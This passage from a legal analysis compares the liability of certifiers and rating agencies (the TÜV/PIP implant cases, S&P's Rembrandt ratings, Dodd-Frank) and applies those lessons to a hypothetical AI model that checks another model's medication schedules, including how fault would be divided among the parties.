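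The district court ruled against Schmitt, holding that she had not shown that her own implants contained the industrial gel, and that a risk of rupture was not an injury. The appeal court also ruled against her, holding that TÜV's work served to get products onto the market and not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody had reason to suspect the maker.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required. The EU court's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the maker's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to find out whether the certificate should stand.

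TÜV's side had argued that the directive made all these powers optional. The court accepted that notified bodies need some discretion, since the directive requires them to be independent and expert. But it held that unlimited discretion would make their obligations meaningless, because a body could then ignore evidence that a device was dangerous.

The court also rejected the German appeal court's view of the purpose of the checks, holding that the notified body's involvement was meant to protect patients. But it left the question of whether patients could sue to national law. An EU directive can aim to protect people without giving them a claim for damages, and the 1993 directive did not say how a notified body could become liable. Winau and colleagues report that many German legal scholars find this incoherent, and largely agree with them.

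### Germany: nobody won

The Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017, ending her case. The lower courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious, so on their findings the duty to investigate had never arisen.

In 2020 the same court allowed patients to sue a notified body in tort if it had culpably broken the rules on assessing devices, because those rules exist to protect patients. They still could not rely on the body's contract with the maker.

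Winau and colleagues explain why patients' claims against notified bodies matter. A maker that loses sales because a notified body wrongly refused a certificate can sue the body for breach of contract. If patients could never sue over a wrongly granted certificate, refusing would always be riskier for the body than approving. Company B faces a milder version of this problem, because a clinic that gets too many mistaken rejections can take its business elsewhere.

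The change did not help the PIP claimants in Germany. In November 2023 TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reported the final dismissal of the last German claim and a total of more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour. Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

### France: the missing gel

French courts changed their minds several times.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
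|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV did nothing wrong |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturns the 2015 ruling and sends the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV is liable to a second group of claimants |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV is liable, but only from September 2006 |
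| 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Rejects the claims of over 200 women living in Sweden |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirms that TÜV was at fault and sends the open questions to Lyon |

After the Toulon ruling, TÜV had to pay 5.8 million euros to about 1,700 women while its appeal was pending. When it won that appeal in 2015, the women were told to pay the money back.

The French courts decided the cases on evidence of how much gel PIP bought and how many implants it made. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its purchasing database but did not falsify the entries for Nusil. Those entries showed that purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined.

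TÜV's auditors went through PIP's purchasing department during an audit in November 2004. Some of them told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. The Aix-en-Provence court concluded that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking the supplier how much it had delivered would also have confirmed the problem.

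TÜV replied that the comparison was much harder than it seemed. It said an auditor would have had to find the orders for one gel among those for many raw materials, work out how much gel each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It also said professional standards required only periodic audits and sampling unless there were already signs of trouble. The Cour de cassation rejected these arguments and upheld the finding of fault.

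The Cour de cassation overturned the Aix appeal court's ruling on when TÜV's liability began. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the audit that should have revealed it took place in November 2004. TÜV's carelessness could not have caused earlier sales.

The court also held TÜV's French subsidiary liable, because it had taken part in the audits and had made the same mistake in the purchasing department. The court rejected the subsidiary's argument that only the notified body, not its subcontractor, answers for a certificate. A company whose model runs inside another vendor's checking product, as Claude does in Microsoft's Critique, might therefore face a direct claim in France. The company would have a better defence than TÜV's subsidiary if it had supplied only a general-purpose model and had no part in designing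 the check.

### Payments since the rulings

The Cour d'appel d’Aix-en-Provence admitted 13,456 claimants and upheld a provisional 3,000 euros each for anxiety, with medical experts to assess the rest of their damages (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had received a TÜV-certified implant model. The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that the court later made individual awards to 13 women, averaging 16,555 euros each.

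In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV to pay more than ten million euros, or about 16,500 euros each, to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them from Britain, according to Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). The court again relied on the gap between gel ordered and implants made. Two further Cour de cassation rulings, from January and June 2024, confirmed that the certifier could be liable for not making unannounced inspections (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

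The Lyon appeal court still has to decide the questions sent to it in 2023, including the period for which TÜV Rheinland is liable. No ruling seems to have been reported so far, and TÜV Rheinland has pointed out that any judgment could go back to the Cour de cassation. The total cost is still unknown more than sixteen years after the fraud came to light.

### Why the same inspections led to opposite results

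After 2017, the highest courts in Germany and France applied the same rule, that a notified body must act on warning signs, but differed mainly on whether there had been any. The German courts relied on a finding that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records, and they saw no other grounds for suspicion. The French courts had evidence from a criminal investigation, including the purchasing database and interviews with the auditors, which showed that the auditors had been in the department where the problem was visible.

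The basic facts of the fraud are in dispute. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. If so, an auditor who compared the quantities would have found nothing odd. The French courts found that PIP had not altered the Nusil figures, and their finding of fault depends on this.

The German result is also awkward because a certifier that never checks a manufacturer's records may never see the warning sign needed to trigger its duty to investigate. The French approach is better on this point, though a mismatch that looks obvious after a police investigation may have been less obvious to an auditor reviewing hundreds of orders.

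Differences in national law also helped the French claimants. French law has a general rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, including purely financial loss, so distributors of the implants could join the women in suing TÜV. German law is more restrictive, and a claim like Schmitt's requires the breach of a rule meant to protect people like her. The French courts also awarded women damages for anxiety, while the district court in Schmitt's case required proof of damage to her health.

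A patient injured by an approved overdose might therefore have a better claim against a certifier in France than in Germany. The difference would matter even more to the accountant's client, whose loss is purely financial.

### The audit rules after PIP

The EU has since changed its rules for medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to audit makers without warning at least once every five years and to test a sample of the devices or of the production process. For the highest-risk devices, the body must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials a maker bought match the number of devices it finished. The French courts said TÜV should have made this comparison.

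The change makes a notified body's defence harder, because it must now check even without a warning sign. But a factory could still go almost five years between surprise visits, and a small sample could miss a defect that the maker introduces at random.

### When AI systems need a notified body

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies too, but for few systems. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" AI, which comes in two groups.

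The Act lists the first group by use, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Most companies that make these systems assess themselves. But makers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, must use a notified body unless they have fully applied official technical standards. The European standards organisations were still writing those standards in 2026, as Langenbucher notes.

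The second group is products that already need outside assessment under older safety laws, such as many medical devices and some machinery, and in which AI is either the product itself or a safety component. The existing notified body also checks the AI requirements.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses and from August 2027 to regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The medical device rules apply in the meantime.

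Under the AI Act, a notified body audits the maker's quality system and technical documentation for the systems it assesses, and may test those systems during later audits. The Act does not require surprise audits, so in this respect it is closer to the rules that failed in the PIP case than to the ones that replaced them.

Article 31(9) requires notified bodies to hold appropriate liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. This does not necessarily mean that people injured by a bad system can sue the notified body. In *Schmitt*, the Court of Justice held that a similar insurance duty in the 1993 directive did not by itself oblige states to let victims sue. The insurance can also cover a notified body's liability to the company that hired it.

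Winau and colleagues, writing about the 2021 draft of the Act, argue that its assessment rules protect the people an AI system affects, and that German law would let those people sue a notified body that carelessly broke the rules. Some German scholars took the opposite view of the medical device rules, partly because the maker is responsible for the product's safety. No court has decided the question for AI. Until one does, how much the insurance helps an injured person depends on their national law on certifiers.

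### Can a checking model need its own certificate?

A checking model can itself be a regulated product. In *Snitem* (2017), the Court of Justice considered software that helped doctors prescribe by comparing a patient's data with the medicines the patient was about to receive. It held that a function that detects excessive doses or dangerous drug interactions makes such software a medical device, even if it never touches the patient. Company B's dose checker also detects excessive doses.

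If B sells its model for that purpose, B will therefore usually need a notified body to certify it under the device rules, and the AI Act will then treat the model as high-risk. The patient might consider suing a fourth company, the notified body that certified B's model.

If B instead sells a general-purpose reviewer and says nothing about medicine, it would need no certificate, because whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker gives it. A clinic that turns the reviewer into a dose checker may take on the maker's obligations. The accountant's checker needs no assessment, because preparing tax returns is not on the AI Act's list.

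Outside these regulated uses, no one is required to audit the checker. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) considers software that could block unsafe commands from the AI agents running a building. He argues that someone must audit this software, state its margin of error and offer a remedy when it wrongly blocks or permits a command. He still prefers an imperfect check to none.

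### What changes when the checker sees every output

TÜV's main defence was that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test implants. Company B can't use that defence, because it reads the schedule that harms the patient. It usually can't claim fraud either, because the fatal dose is visible in that schedule and A's model doesn't substitute a safe one for the review.

B's best argument is that it checked the output with a properly tested model and still missed the error. That argument will depend on the model's measured miss rate and on what B told the clinic. TÜV could not make this argument about the gel because it never tested any.

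*Schmitt* concerns notified bodies under an old directive and doesn't bind B. But a court deciding whether B was careless could easily borrow the idea that a certifier must act on evidence that something is wrong. Such evidence might resemble that in the PIP case, where no single purchase order was suspicious and the problem appeared only when someone compared a year's orders with a year's production.

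B's model checks one schedule at a time, but B has the records of all of them. Suppose B's model normally rejects 60 of every 1,000 schedules from the clinic, but only 10 after an update to A's model. A's drafts may have improved, or their errors may have changed into a kind that B's model doesn't detect. Having a pharmacist read a few hundred approved schedules would help to show which, and would cost B little, much like a call to the gel supplier. Other signs of missed errors could include reports from other clinics of errors that B's model approved, or a group of patients, such as infants, whose schedules it never rejects.

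The directive also gives an idea of what B should do next. A notified body that found a certificate unjustified had to suspend, withdraw or restrict it, depending on how serious the problem was, unless the maker corrected the problem. B could retest its model on A's new drafts, warn its customers, or stop approving infants' doses until it had fixed the fault.

The date of the first clear sign of a problem would matter in court, as it did in France. A patient injured before the rejections fell would have to show some other fault by B, such as poor testing before launch. If the patient was injured six months later, B's logs could be the best evidence against it.

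B might keep fewer logs, or not analyse them, so that it could claim to have seen nothing. That could work for a notified body under the German courts' reasoning, but it is a weaker strategy for B because the EU's new product liability rules let a court presume a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence it has been ordered to produce. A court could also find B careless for approving thousands of doses without ever looking at the results.

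## When have credit rating agencies had to pay for wrong ratings?

A credit rating agency is more like company B than TÜV Rheinland was, because it runs a model on a specific product and issues a verdict on it.

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower or a financial product is to pay what it owes, in full and on time. Agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch express it as a grade. AAA is the highest, and anything below BBB is speculative, or "junk". Most investors have neither the time nor the skill to examine a borrower themselves, so they act on the grade, as De Bruyne explains in *Liability of credit rating agencies* (2016).

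According to Guo's *Credit Rating Agency Reform*, the fees that sellers of debt paid for ratings made up 90 to 95% of the agencies' revenue in the decade before the financial crisis that began in 2007. A seller who expects a low grade from one agency can try another, so every agency has a reason to be generous.

A rating is also a statistical judgment. In the Australian case below, a product qualified for AAA if it failed in fewer than 728 of 100,000 simulations (0.728%). Some AAA products can therefore be expected to fail even if the agency makes no mistakes, just as a well-built checker will approve some wrong doses. An investor who sues has to show a fault in how the agency reached its rating.

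### The Rembrandt notes

In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN Amro invented a product that a witness later called "grotesquely complicated". It was a bet of up to 15 times the investors' money on the price of insurance against defaults by companies in two market indices. After losses, the stake could be raised up to that limit, which ABN Amro compared to a gambler doubling his bets. If the product's value fell below 10% of the original investment, it closed and the investors lost almost everything.

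ABN Amro wanted an AAA rating from S&P. According to the trial judge in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (Jagot, 2012), the bank had a good idea of how S&P would model the product, partly because it had hired two former S&P employees. It worked out a set of inputs that would pass the 0.728% test and pressed S&P to adopt them.

One important input was volatility, meaning how sharply the insurance prices moved. S&P had assumed 35% for another product that used the same indices, but at 35%, with the bank's other inputs, this product would not have earned AAA. ABN Amro told S&P in writing five times that the historical average was 15%, when it was about 28%. S&P believed the bank and did not calculate the figure itself, although it could easily have done so.

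S&P's analysts also had to assume how long the insurance prices would stay low, and they chose one year. With two years and everything else the same, the product failed the AAA test. Jagot could find no rational reason for choosing one year over two except that it gave the desired result.

The notes that ended up with the councils came later, and S&P's conduct over them was worse. By October 2006 its staff had decided that the volatility assumption had to rise from 15% to 25%, and they knew that market prices had moved against the product. ABN Amro described the new notes as a carbon copy of an earlier issue, and S&P rated them AAA on 31 October without running its model. Using either the higher volatility or the current prices alone would have ruled out an AAA rating.

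Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), which managed deposits for councils in New South Wales, bought the notes and sold about A$16 million of them to 13 of those councils. Insurance prices rose during the financial crisis and stayed high. S&P cut the rating to BBB+ in February 2008, after the notes had lost more than 60% of their value. The notes closed in October, and the councils got back less than 10% of their money.

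The parties match those in the tax case fairly well. ABN Amro made the flawed product, S&P approved it, and LGFS passed it on to client councils that trusted it. Justice Jagot held all three liable to the councils. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* describes her judgment as the first believed to be against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct.

S&P was liable because it had no reasonable grounds for its opinion; the product's failure alone would not have been enough. Proper testing would not protect company B if it had taken company A's word for a figure it could have checked, or had reused last month's approval because A called the new return a copy. Developers could easily build the second failure into software by accident, for example by storing and reusing verdicts to save money.

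A producer that knows which model will check its drafts can adjust them until they pass, much as ABN Amro tuned the inputs. The checker's miss rate on earlier drafts is then a poor guide to its miss rate on the new ones.

### Why S&P owed the councils a duty

On appeal in 2014, S&P accepted that its rating was flawed but denied that it owed the councils a duty of care. It argued that it had no contract with them and did not know who they were. It also said that it published tens of thousands of opinions that almost anyone could read, so a duty to all its readers would have no limit.

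The appeal court rejected this argument, as Clarke and Edwards (2014) explain in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*. S&P did not need to know the councils' names, because it knew that the people relying on the rating would be buyers of these notes. It also knew that the issue was 40 million dollars and the minimum purchase was 500,000, so there could be at most 80 buyers. The notes ran for only ten years.

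The court also considered whether the councils could have protected themselves. The rating was their only information about the risk of default, and they could not check it. According to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals*, S&P's duty covered only care in forming and expressing its opinion on credit risk. S&P did not have to advise anyone on whether to buy.

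S&P told investors in its disclaimers not to base decisions on its ratings. De Bruyne notes that the court found this inconsistent with the reason people pay for ratings. S&P could use a disclaimer to make clear that it was not recommending a purchase, but not to excuse itself from taking care over the rating. A vendor that sells approvals of AI output and tells customers in the small print not to rely on them would face the same objection.

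This reasoning helps the accountant's client on the size of the class but not on reliance. The rating was decisive for every council that bought the notes, whereas the accountant saw B's approval but could also have read the return. A court might therefore find that the accountant was able to check it.

English courts may not follow the Australian decision. Clarke and Edwards, lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills, object that the judges never really asked whether it was reasonable to rely on a rating alone. They think an investor who cannot assess a product should pay an adviser or buy something else. That criticism is fair when the buyer is a bank but less convincing when it is a small council. These councils did have an adviser, but it was selling them the notes.

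### Three equal shares

Jagot held ABN Amro, S&P and the adviser each responsible for a third of the councils' losses, even though ABN Amro had given S&P the false figure. LGFS had to sell the notes it still held at a loss of nearly 16 million dollars, and ABN Amro and S&P each had to pay half of that loss. Jagot also refused to reduce anyone's damages for carelessness in buying the notes.

Jagot's orders in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 6)* (2013) show how this worked for one council. Bathurst had lost $932,956.90. It could claim a third of that, $310,985.63, from ABN Amro and the same from S&P. It could claim the whole sum from LGFS, apparently because LGFS had also broken a stricter duty of loyalty to its clients. LGFS could then recover a third from each of the other two. Bathurst could not collect more than its total loss. The judge dismissed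 ABN Amro's and S&P's claims against each other, so neither could pass its share to the other.

The appeal court kept the equal split for negligence, according to Jones Day. But the councils had also won under a section of Australia's Corporations Act on materially false statements, and Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* explains that the court refused to divide liability under that section. A council could therefore recover all its damages from S&P alone. Australia's High Court took the same view of the statute in another case in 2015.

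If the 900,000-euro loss in the tax case were split equally, company A, company B and the accountant would each owe 300,000 euros. A court would not have to split it that way, because in *Bathurst* the bank knew that the rating was unreliable and the adviser had hidden its own interest in selling the notes, whereas A, B and the accountant may only have been careless.

### Ratings as opinions in the United States

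American investors have found it much harder to win a judgment. Rating agencies there describe themselves as part of the financial press and argue that the First Amendment protects their ratings as opinions. If a court accepts this, an investor may have to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

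De Bruyne sets out the limits of this defence. It is strongest for ratings published to the world and weakest for those given only to a small group of buyers in a private sale. An agency also looks less like a newspaper when it helps design the product it rates, or when its fee depends on giving the rating the seller wants. A federal appeals court refused to treat Fitch as a journalist partly because Fitch had helped plan the deal and had rated it for a client rather than because it was news.

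In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley*, investors who had bought debt from a fund holding mortgage-related assets sued the agencies that rated it. A federal judge in New York allowed fraud claims against the agencies to proceed in 2009. The ratings had gone only to a select group of investors, so they did not have the usual First Amendment protection. A disclaimer calling the ratings opinions did not defeat the claims, because the investors had alleged enough facts to suggest that the agencies did not genuinely believe their own ratings. The judge thought that even experienced investors could reasonably rely on the ratings, because the agencies had seen information that buyers could not get. The parties settled in 2013, before trial.

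The largest payment came in February 2015, when S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. The Justice Department had sued S&P in 2013, alleging that it inflated its ratings of mortgage products to win business while telling the public that its ratings were independent. S&P argued that its claims of independence were only sales talk, but the judge let the case continue. S&P did not admit breaking the law, so the settlement is weak evidence of what a court would have decided.

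Company B would have difficulty using the opinion defence. It sends its verdict to one clinic about one patient, whereas a newspaper editorial addresses the public. A credit rating is also a prediction, which nobody can show to be false on the day it is published, but "Dose approved for this patient" is a statement about a schedule that is already right or wrong. Approving the tax return is sometimes closer to issuing a rating, because where the law is unsettled, the approval may amount to a prediction of how a court would rule.

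### The European rule

Since 2013, Article 35a of the EU's regulation on credit rating agencies has allowed investors and issuers to claim damages if an agency breaks a listed regulatory requirement intentionally or with gross negligence. The breach must have affected the rating, and an investor must have relied on the rating reasonably or with due care. Ordinary carelessness or a wrong rating is not enough for a claim.

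De Bruyne points out that the regulation leaves the meaning of "gross negligence" and "reasonably relied" to national law, so the same conduct could lead to different results in different states. National law also governs claims for ordinary negligence. An investor might therefore do better under a general fault rule such as France's than under the regulation's own liability article.

S&P's second Rembrandt rating might have met even the stricter test, because its staff already knew that the volatility figure was wrong. For the first rating, S&P was clearly careless to believe the bank's figure without checking it, but whether it was *grossly* careless is debatable.

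A similar rule for AI checkers would protect company B in most cases, because when a properly tested model misses an error, no one has been grossly negligent. Under the EU's new product liability directive, B would still be strictly liable to the injured patient if its checker was defective. But B would be liable to the tax client, who suffered the same 900,000-euro loss, only if B had been grossly negligent.

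### The agencies that refused to be quoted

American lawmakers tried to make rating agencies more accountable after the crisis. A company that sells securities to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes experts such as auditors liable for material errors in work they consent to have quoted there, unless they made a reasonable investigation. An SEC rule exempted the main rating agencies until the Dodd-Frank Act abolished the exemption in July 2010.

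S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, responded by refusing consent and withdrawing their ratings from public offering documents, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. SEC rules required sellers of loan-backed securities to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. Sellers could not do so without the agencies' consent, and the market froze. Ford's finance company had to halt a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans.

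The SEC backed down almost at once. On 22 July 2010, Cross's *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (2010) announced that SEC staff would let sellers leave ratings out of their registration statements for six months. Orrick's *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit "No Action" Letter* reports that the staff extended this indefinitely in November. The arrangement was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and others asked the SEC to end it, arguing that it contradicted the Act.

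The agencies kept rating these securities and investors kept using the ratings, but the legal responsibility disappeared. Vendors of checking models could do something similar if a law made them liable for every "approval". Company B could sell the same check, call its output a "confidence score" and forbid customers to quote it as a certificate.

B would probably have less power than the rating agencies had. Four agencies could stop a market because buyers insisted on their ratings and the rules required sellers to disclose them. A clinic can replace B with another vendor or a pharmacist. But if a regulator required clinics to get an independent AI check before releasing a schedule, and only a few vendors offered one, a joint refusal by those vendors might work again.

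### Did the threat of liability improve ratings?

Dodd-Frank also made it easier to sue an agency for fraud. An investor now only had to allege facts strongly suggesting that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly. The Act gave the SEC more power to punish inaccurate ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) tested whether the Act improved ratings.

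They collected 26,625 announcements of ratings on American corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012, 8,019 of them after the Act, and compared the two periods, adjusting for differences in the companies' profits, debts, size and share-price volatility. If liability had made the agencies more careful, ratings should have become more accurate, and investors should have reacted to them more strongly. If it had only made the agencies defensive, ratings should have become lower and less informative, because investors sue over high ratings on companies that fail and hardly ever over low ratings on companies that survive.

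| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a junk rating, other things equal | 1 | 1.19 |
| Odds of a false warning, other things equal | 1 | 1.84 |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 1.023% | 0.654% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 2.461% | 1.248% |

A false warning here means a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year. The results fit the defensive explanation because they were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more business to lose from a damaged reputation. In those industries, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold.

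The increase in false warnings appears only after the study's adjustments, so it depends on how well they capture the economic recovery. The raw share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% as the economy recovered. "False warning" is also a harsh label, because few junk bonds default within any one year, although the result held when Dimitrov and colleagues allowed two years. More importantly, no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so the study could measure the downside of extra caution but not its main benefit, which would be fewer good grades for companies about to fail.

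The Dodd-Frank Act also ended an exemption that had let companies share private information with rating agencies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) reports that downgrades became less timely as a result. Investors may have reacted less to downgrades because the agencies knew less. Guo found only a handful of complaints against agencies in the five years after the Act, and no federal trial court decision in a securities class action of the kind the Act was meant to encourage.

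Later studies disagree about whether ratings got worse. *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act* (Ahmed, Wang and Xu, 2024) found that agencies relied more on measurable facts about companies after the Act, and that their ratings became better at predicting defaults. *Do Rating Agencies Apply Standards Consistently?* also describes ratings that follow a company's figures more mechanically, but with some information lost. The findings can be partly reconciled if agencies worried about lawsuits prefer numbers they can defend in court, which would remove some careless judgments along with some useful ones.

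European evidence is closer to the first study. Jones, Alsakka and colleagues found less inflation but more unwarranted downgrades and false warnings in the ratings of financial institutions after the EU's reforms. Over-caution can also hurt the companies being rated. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that low-rated American companies borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar unrated companies.

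### What a defensive checker would look like

Company B could become defensive much more easily than a rating agency, by changing one threshold in its software. In the clinic example, 200 of the 10,000 schedules are wrong. B's checker currently misses 80 of those and rejects 490 correct ones. If B, afraid of lawsuits, made the checker so strict that it missed only 40 but rejected 15% of the correct schedules, the clinic's staff would see 1,630 rejections. About nine in ten of them, 1,470, would be mistaken.

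The stricter checker would stop 40 more errors and make patients safer if the staff still read every rejection carefully. But if they started to click through rejections, as investors apparently learned to discount downgrades, more errors could reach patients than with the old checker. B would still be in a better legal position, because it could dispute causation.

But the clinic can detect this kind of caution, which investors mostly can't. If a company with a junk rating survives, nobody can prove the rating was wrong, because the company might have been lucky. A pharmacist who opens a rejected schedule can usually tell within minutes whether the dose was right. The clinic can count the mistaken rejections, show them to B and switch vendors if B does nothing. Its contract can also cap both the rate of mistaken rejections and the miss rate, so that B cannot meet one limit by exceeding the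 other.

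## How do courts divide the loss among three parties at fault?

If a court finds that company A, company B and the clinic were all careless, it still has to decide whose carelessness caused the patient's injury, and then how much of the 900,000 euros each should bear.

### Would the patient have been injured anyway?

Causation is simple for company A, because its draft contained the overdose. For company B, the court has to ask what would have happened if B's model had rejected the schedule. If the clinic's software blocks rejected schedules, the patient would never have received the dose, so the approval was a cause of the injury. This is true even though A's draft was also a cause, because an injury can have several.

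B's approval was not a cause if the dose would have reached the patient whatever B's model returned. For example, the clinic might release schedules as soon as A's model drafts them and read B's verdicts at the end of the day. Or its staff might routinely click through rejections, which B would try to prove from the clinic's override history. The overall override rate would not be enough, because 490 of the 610 rejections in the earlier example were mistaken, and a pharmacist who overrides a mistaken rejection is doing the job properly. B would have to show how often the staff overrode *correct* rejections, preferably of large overdoses.

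In negligence, an English patient must also show that a careful check would probably have prevented the overdose, and even a careful check misses some errors. Suppose B carelessly sold a cheap setting that missed 80 of the 200 wrong schedules, when a properly tested one would have missed 50. The better setting would have stopped about 30 of the 80 errors that got through, or 37.5%, so this patient would probably have received the overdose anyway. On statistics alone, the patient wins only if B's carelessness more than doubled the miss rate. Courts are cautious about deciding cases that way, though, and the patient may have better evidence, because an expert can run the fatal schedule through the better setting and see whether the model rejects it.

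B may argue that the patient would have suffered the same overdose with no checker at all, because the clinic would have released A's drafts unread. That argument is usually weak when B was paid to check carefully, and it fails completely if the clinic stopped reading schedules because it had bought B's model.

The same test applies to the clinic's own carelessness. Its failure to read the schedule was a cause only if reading it would have exposed the error. Otherwise, the clinic should bear no share of the loss for that failure. The clinic may still have to pay the patient under a non-delegable duty, but it would have a strong claim to recover the whole sum from A and B.

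If a clinic uses two checkers and releases a schedule when either approves it, the usual test of causation can excuse both vendors. When both approve the overdose, each can argue that rejecting it would have changed nothing, because the other's approval was enough. American courts generally treat each of two sufficient causes as a cause, so that neither careless party can escape liability by pointing to the other. This problem doesn't arise if the clinic requires both approvals, because either rejection would have stopped the dose.

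### What the records have to show

A court can answer these questions only if somebody kept the right records. It would need A's draft as the model generated it, B's verdict, the versions of both models, the instructions and effort setting for the check, the time of release, and the score a schedule had to exceed to be released. If the clinic releases anything that B's model scores above 0.90, a fatal schedule that scored 0.92 got through because of the clinic's setting. If B had recommended a threshold of 0.95, the clinic would bear much more of the blame.

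Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, argue that ordinary logs are a poor basis for assigning fault because engineers designed them for finding bugs. They do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came or whether any are missing. Du and Chen's system has each AI agent sign its messages and cite the messages it acted on, and stores them in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. To test a suspected cause, the system removes it, runs the events again and checks whether the harm still happens. It also treats a missing instruction to stop as a possible cause. It can report that someone broke a duty but that this made no difference.

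Asking another model to read the logs and identify the agent at fault is much less reliable. On one benchmark that Du and Chen cite, the best methods of this kind picked the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

Replaying events gives an exact answer only if the companies have kept the same model weights and run them so that the same input always gives the same output. Commercial models usually run on the vendor's servers, where identical requests can produce different answers, so an expert would have to repeat the check many times. If B's model approved the fatal schedule in 95 of 100 runs at the original setting and rejected it in 95 of 100 at a higher one, the patient would have good evidence that the setting mattered. If the model rejected it in 97 of 100 runs at the original setting, the approval looks more like bad luck. Neither kind of replay is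 possible if B has retired the model.

Du and Chen's system also grades each party's responsibility from 0 to 1. Two approvals that were each sufficient on their own get 0.5 each, but the grades need not add up to one, so a court could not use them to divide the loss. The system also cannot account for anything outside its record, such as a phone call in which a doctor told a nurse to ignore the warnings.

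### Dividing 900,000 euros

Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault to company A, 20% to company B and 30% to the clinic. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main American rules for turning such percentages into payments.

Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the full 900,000 euros from any one of the three, who then recovers the others' shares through contribution. Under *proportionate liability*, each party owes the patient only its own share, so the patient has to collect from all three. Mixed systems apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. The table uses 51%, and A's share is just below that.

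| Who can pay | Rule | A pays | B pays | Clinic pays | Patient loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Any of the three | 450,000 | 180,000 | 270,000 | 0 |
| A is bankrupt | Joint and several | 0 | 360,000 | 540,000 | 0 |
| A is bankrupt | Proportionate | 0 | 180,000 | 270,000 | 450,000 |
| A is bankrupt | 51% threshold | 0 | 180,000 | 270,000 | 450,000 |

The rule makes no difference to the final payments while everyone can pay. It decides who suffers when somebody can't.

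If A is bankrupt and liability is joint and several, the table splits A's 450,000 euros between B and the clinic in proportion to their fault, 20 to 30. American courts and statutes commonly divide an insolvent party's share this way. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, the court refused to split such a share equally, and the remaining parties' shares rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. In some states, each defendant at first owes only its own share, but the court reaches the same result by reallocating whatever the patient cannot collect.

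A threshold protects the patient against the bankruptcy of the less blameworthy parties. Lowering it to 50% would not help if A were bankrupt, because only A would become liable for the whole loss. If the clinic were bankrupt, a 50% threshold would make A pay 720,000 euros and B 180,000, so the patient would lose nothing. With a 51% threshold, A would pay only 450,000 and the patient would lose 270,000.

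A court may also combine two parties' shares. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, which took the employer past the state's 60% threshold. A might face the same argument if it had built B's checker into its own product and was legally responsible for it, because their shares would total 70%.

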